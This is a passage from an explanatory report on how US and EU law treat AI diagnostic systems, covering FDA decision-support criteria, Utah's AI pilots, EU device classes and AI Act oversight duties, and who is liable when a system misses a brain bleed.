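The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, and that its output identify missing or unexpected data. Identifying missing data would help a reviewer whose patient lacks a blood result that the software normally uses. It wouldn't help if the system had failed to identify a scan as an option, because the output wouldn't list that scan as missing. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and doesn't set a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch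 in practice. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that showing the sources could make some errors harder to catch.

By these criteria, Nolla's product looks like a device, because it analyses photographs for a medical purpose and patients use it directly. Utah can't waive federal rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the company remains subject to every law the agreement doesn't expressly waive. Doctronic's pilot has raised a similar question, and Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether the FDA should review the renewal system before its use.

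### Device rules and the AI Act in Europe

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III, the strictest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in all three of these classes before they are sold. A text-only system that could be exempt from FDA review would still need this assessment in Europe, and one meant to detect brain bleeds would probably be in a higher class.

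The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

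These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table of deadlines from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage, so a staged system that also decides who is seen first may have to comply by the earlier date.

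Until then, the device rules apply without the AI Act's specific oversight duties. After that, developers will probably have to meet both sets of rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* notes that medical devices, unlike machinery, were not fully exempted from direct application of the Act.

Article 14 gives more weight to automation bias than most rules do, but awareness of the bias offers only modest protection. The physicians in the Lahore trial had training in AI and still followed planted errors. The power to override a system also helps little when the system fails to propose a test, because the overseer has no decision to override. A hospital could better meet the rule's purpose by giving overseers the time and authority to order tests themselves.

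### Who is liable for an early error

Suppose a system leaves a brain bleed off its first list of possible diagnoses, orders no scan and diagnoses migraine. A clinician approves the diagnosis, and the patient later has a second, disabling bleed.

In the United States, the patient could sue the clinician for negligence, mostly under state law. The court would ask whether a reasonably careful clinician would have ordered a scan. For a sudden, severe headache the answer is probably yes, so blaming the software for the first mistake would be a weak defence. The clinician would have a better defence if the disease was rare and the record contained few signs of it. The hospital could be liable for its employee's negligence and for its own carelessness in choosing or monitoring the system.

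The patient could also sue the developer, usually by arguing that a defect in the product's design or warnings caused the injury, though courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The developer would answer that a clinician had reviewed the diagnosis and could have ordered the scan. Presenting the system as advice for a clinician to check therefore strengthens the developer's case for an FDA exemption and makes it easier to blame the clinician for a missed error.

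Contracts can shift the risk further, but in its pilot, Utah prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to restrict its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs.

European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation from developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. A clinician's failure to notice the error doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. National law still governs claims against the clinician.

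The directive also covers systems built from several companies' products. Suppose one company's image reader misses a bleed and another company's agent relies on the reading. If both products are defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide the cost between them. If only the image reader is defective, the patient can sue its maker, and also the agent's maker if that company built the reader into its product.

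In both legal systems, someone still has to establish where the case went wrong. That requires each version of the list, every test that the system requested or a clinician refused, the results as the system received them, and the software version. With these, an expert can add the bleed to the first list and rerun the case to see whether the system then orders a scan. If the hospital has kept only the final summary, the expert will have only a plausible diagnosis of migraine signed by a clinician.
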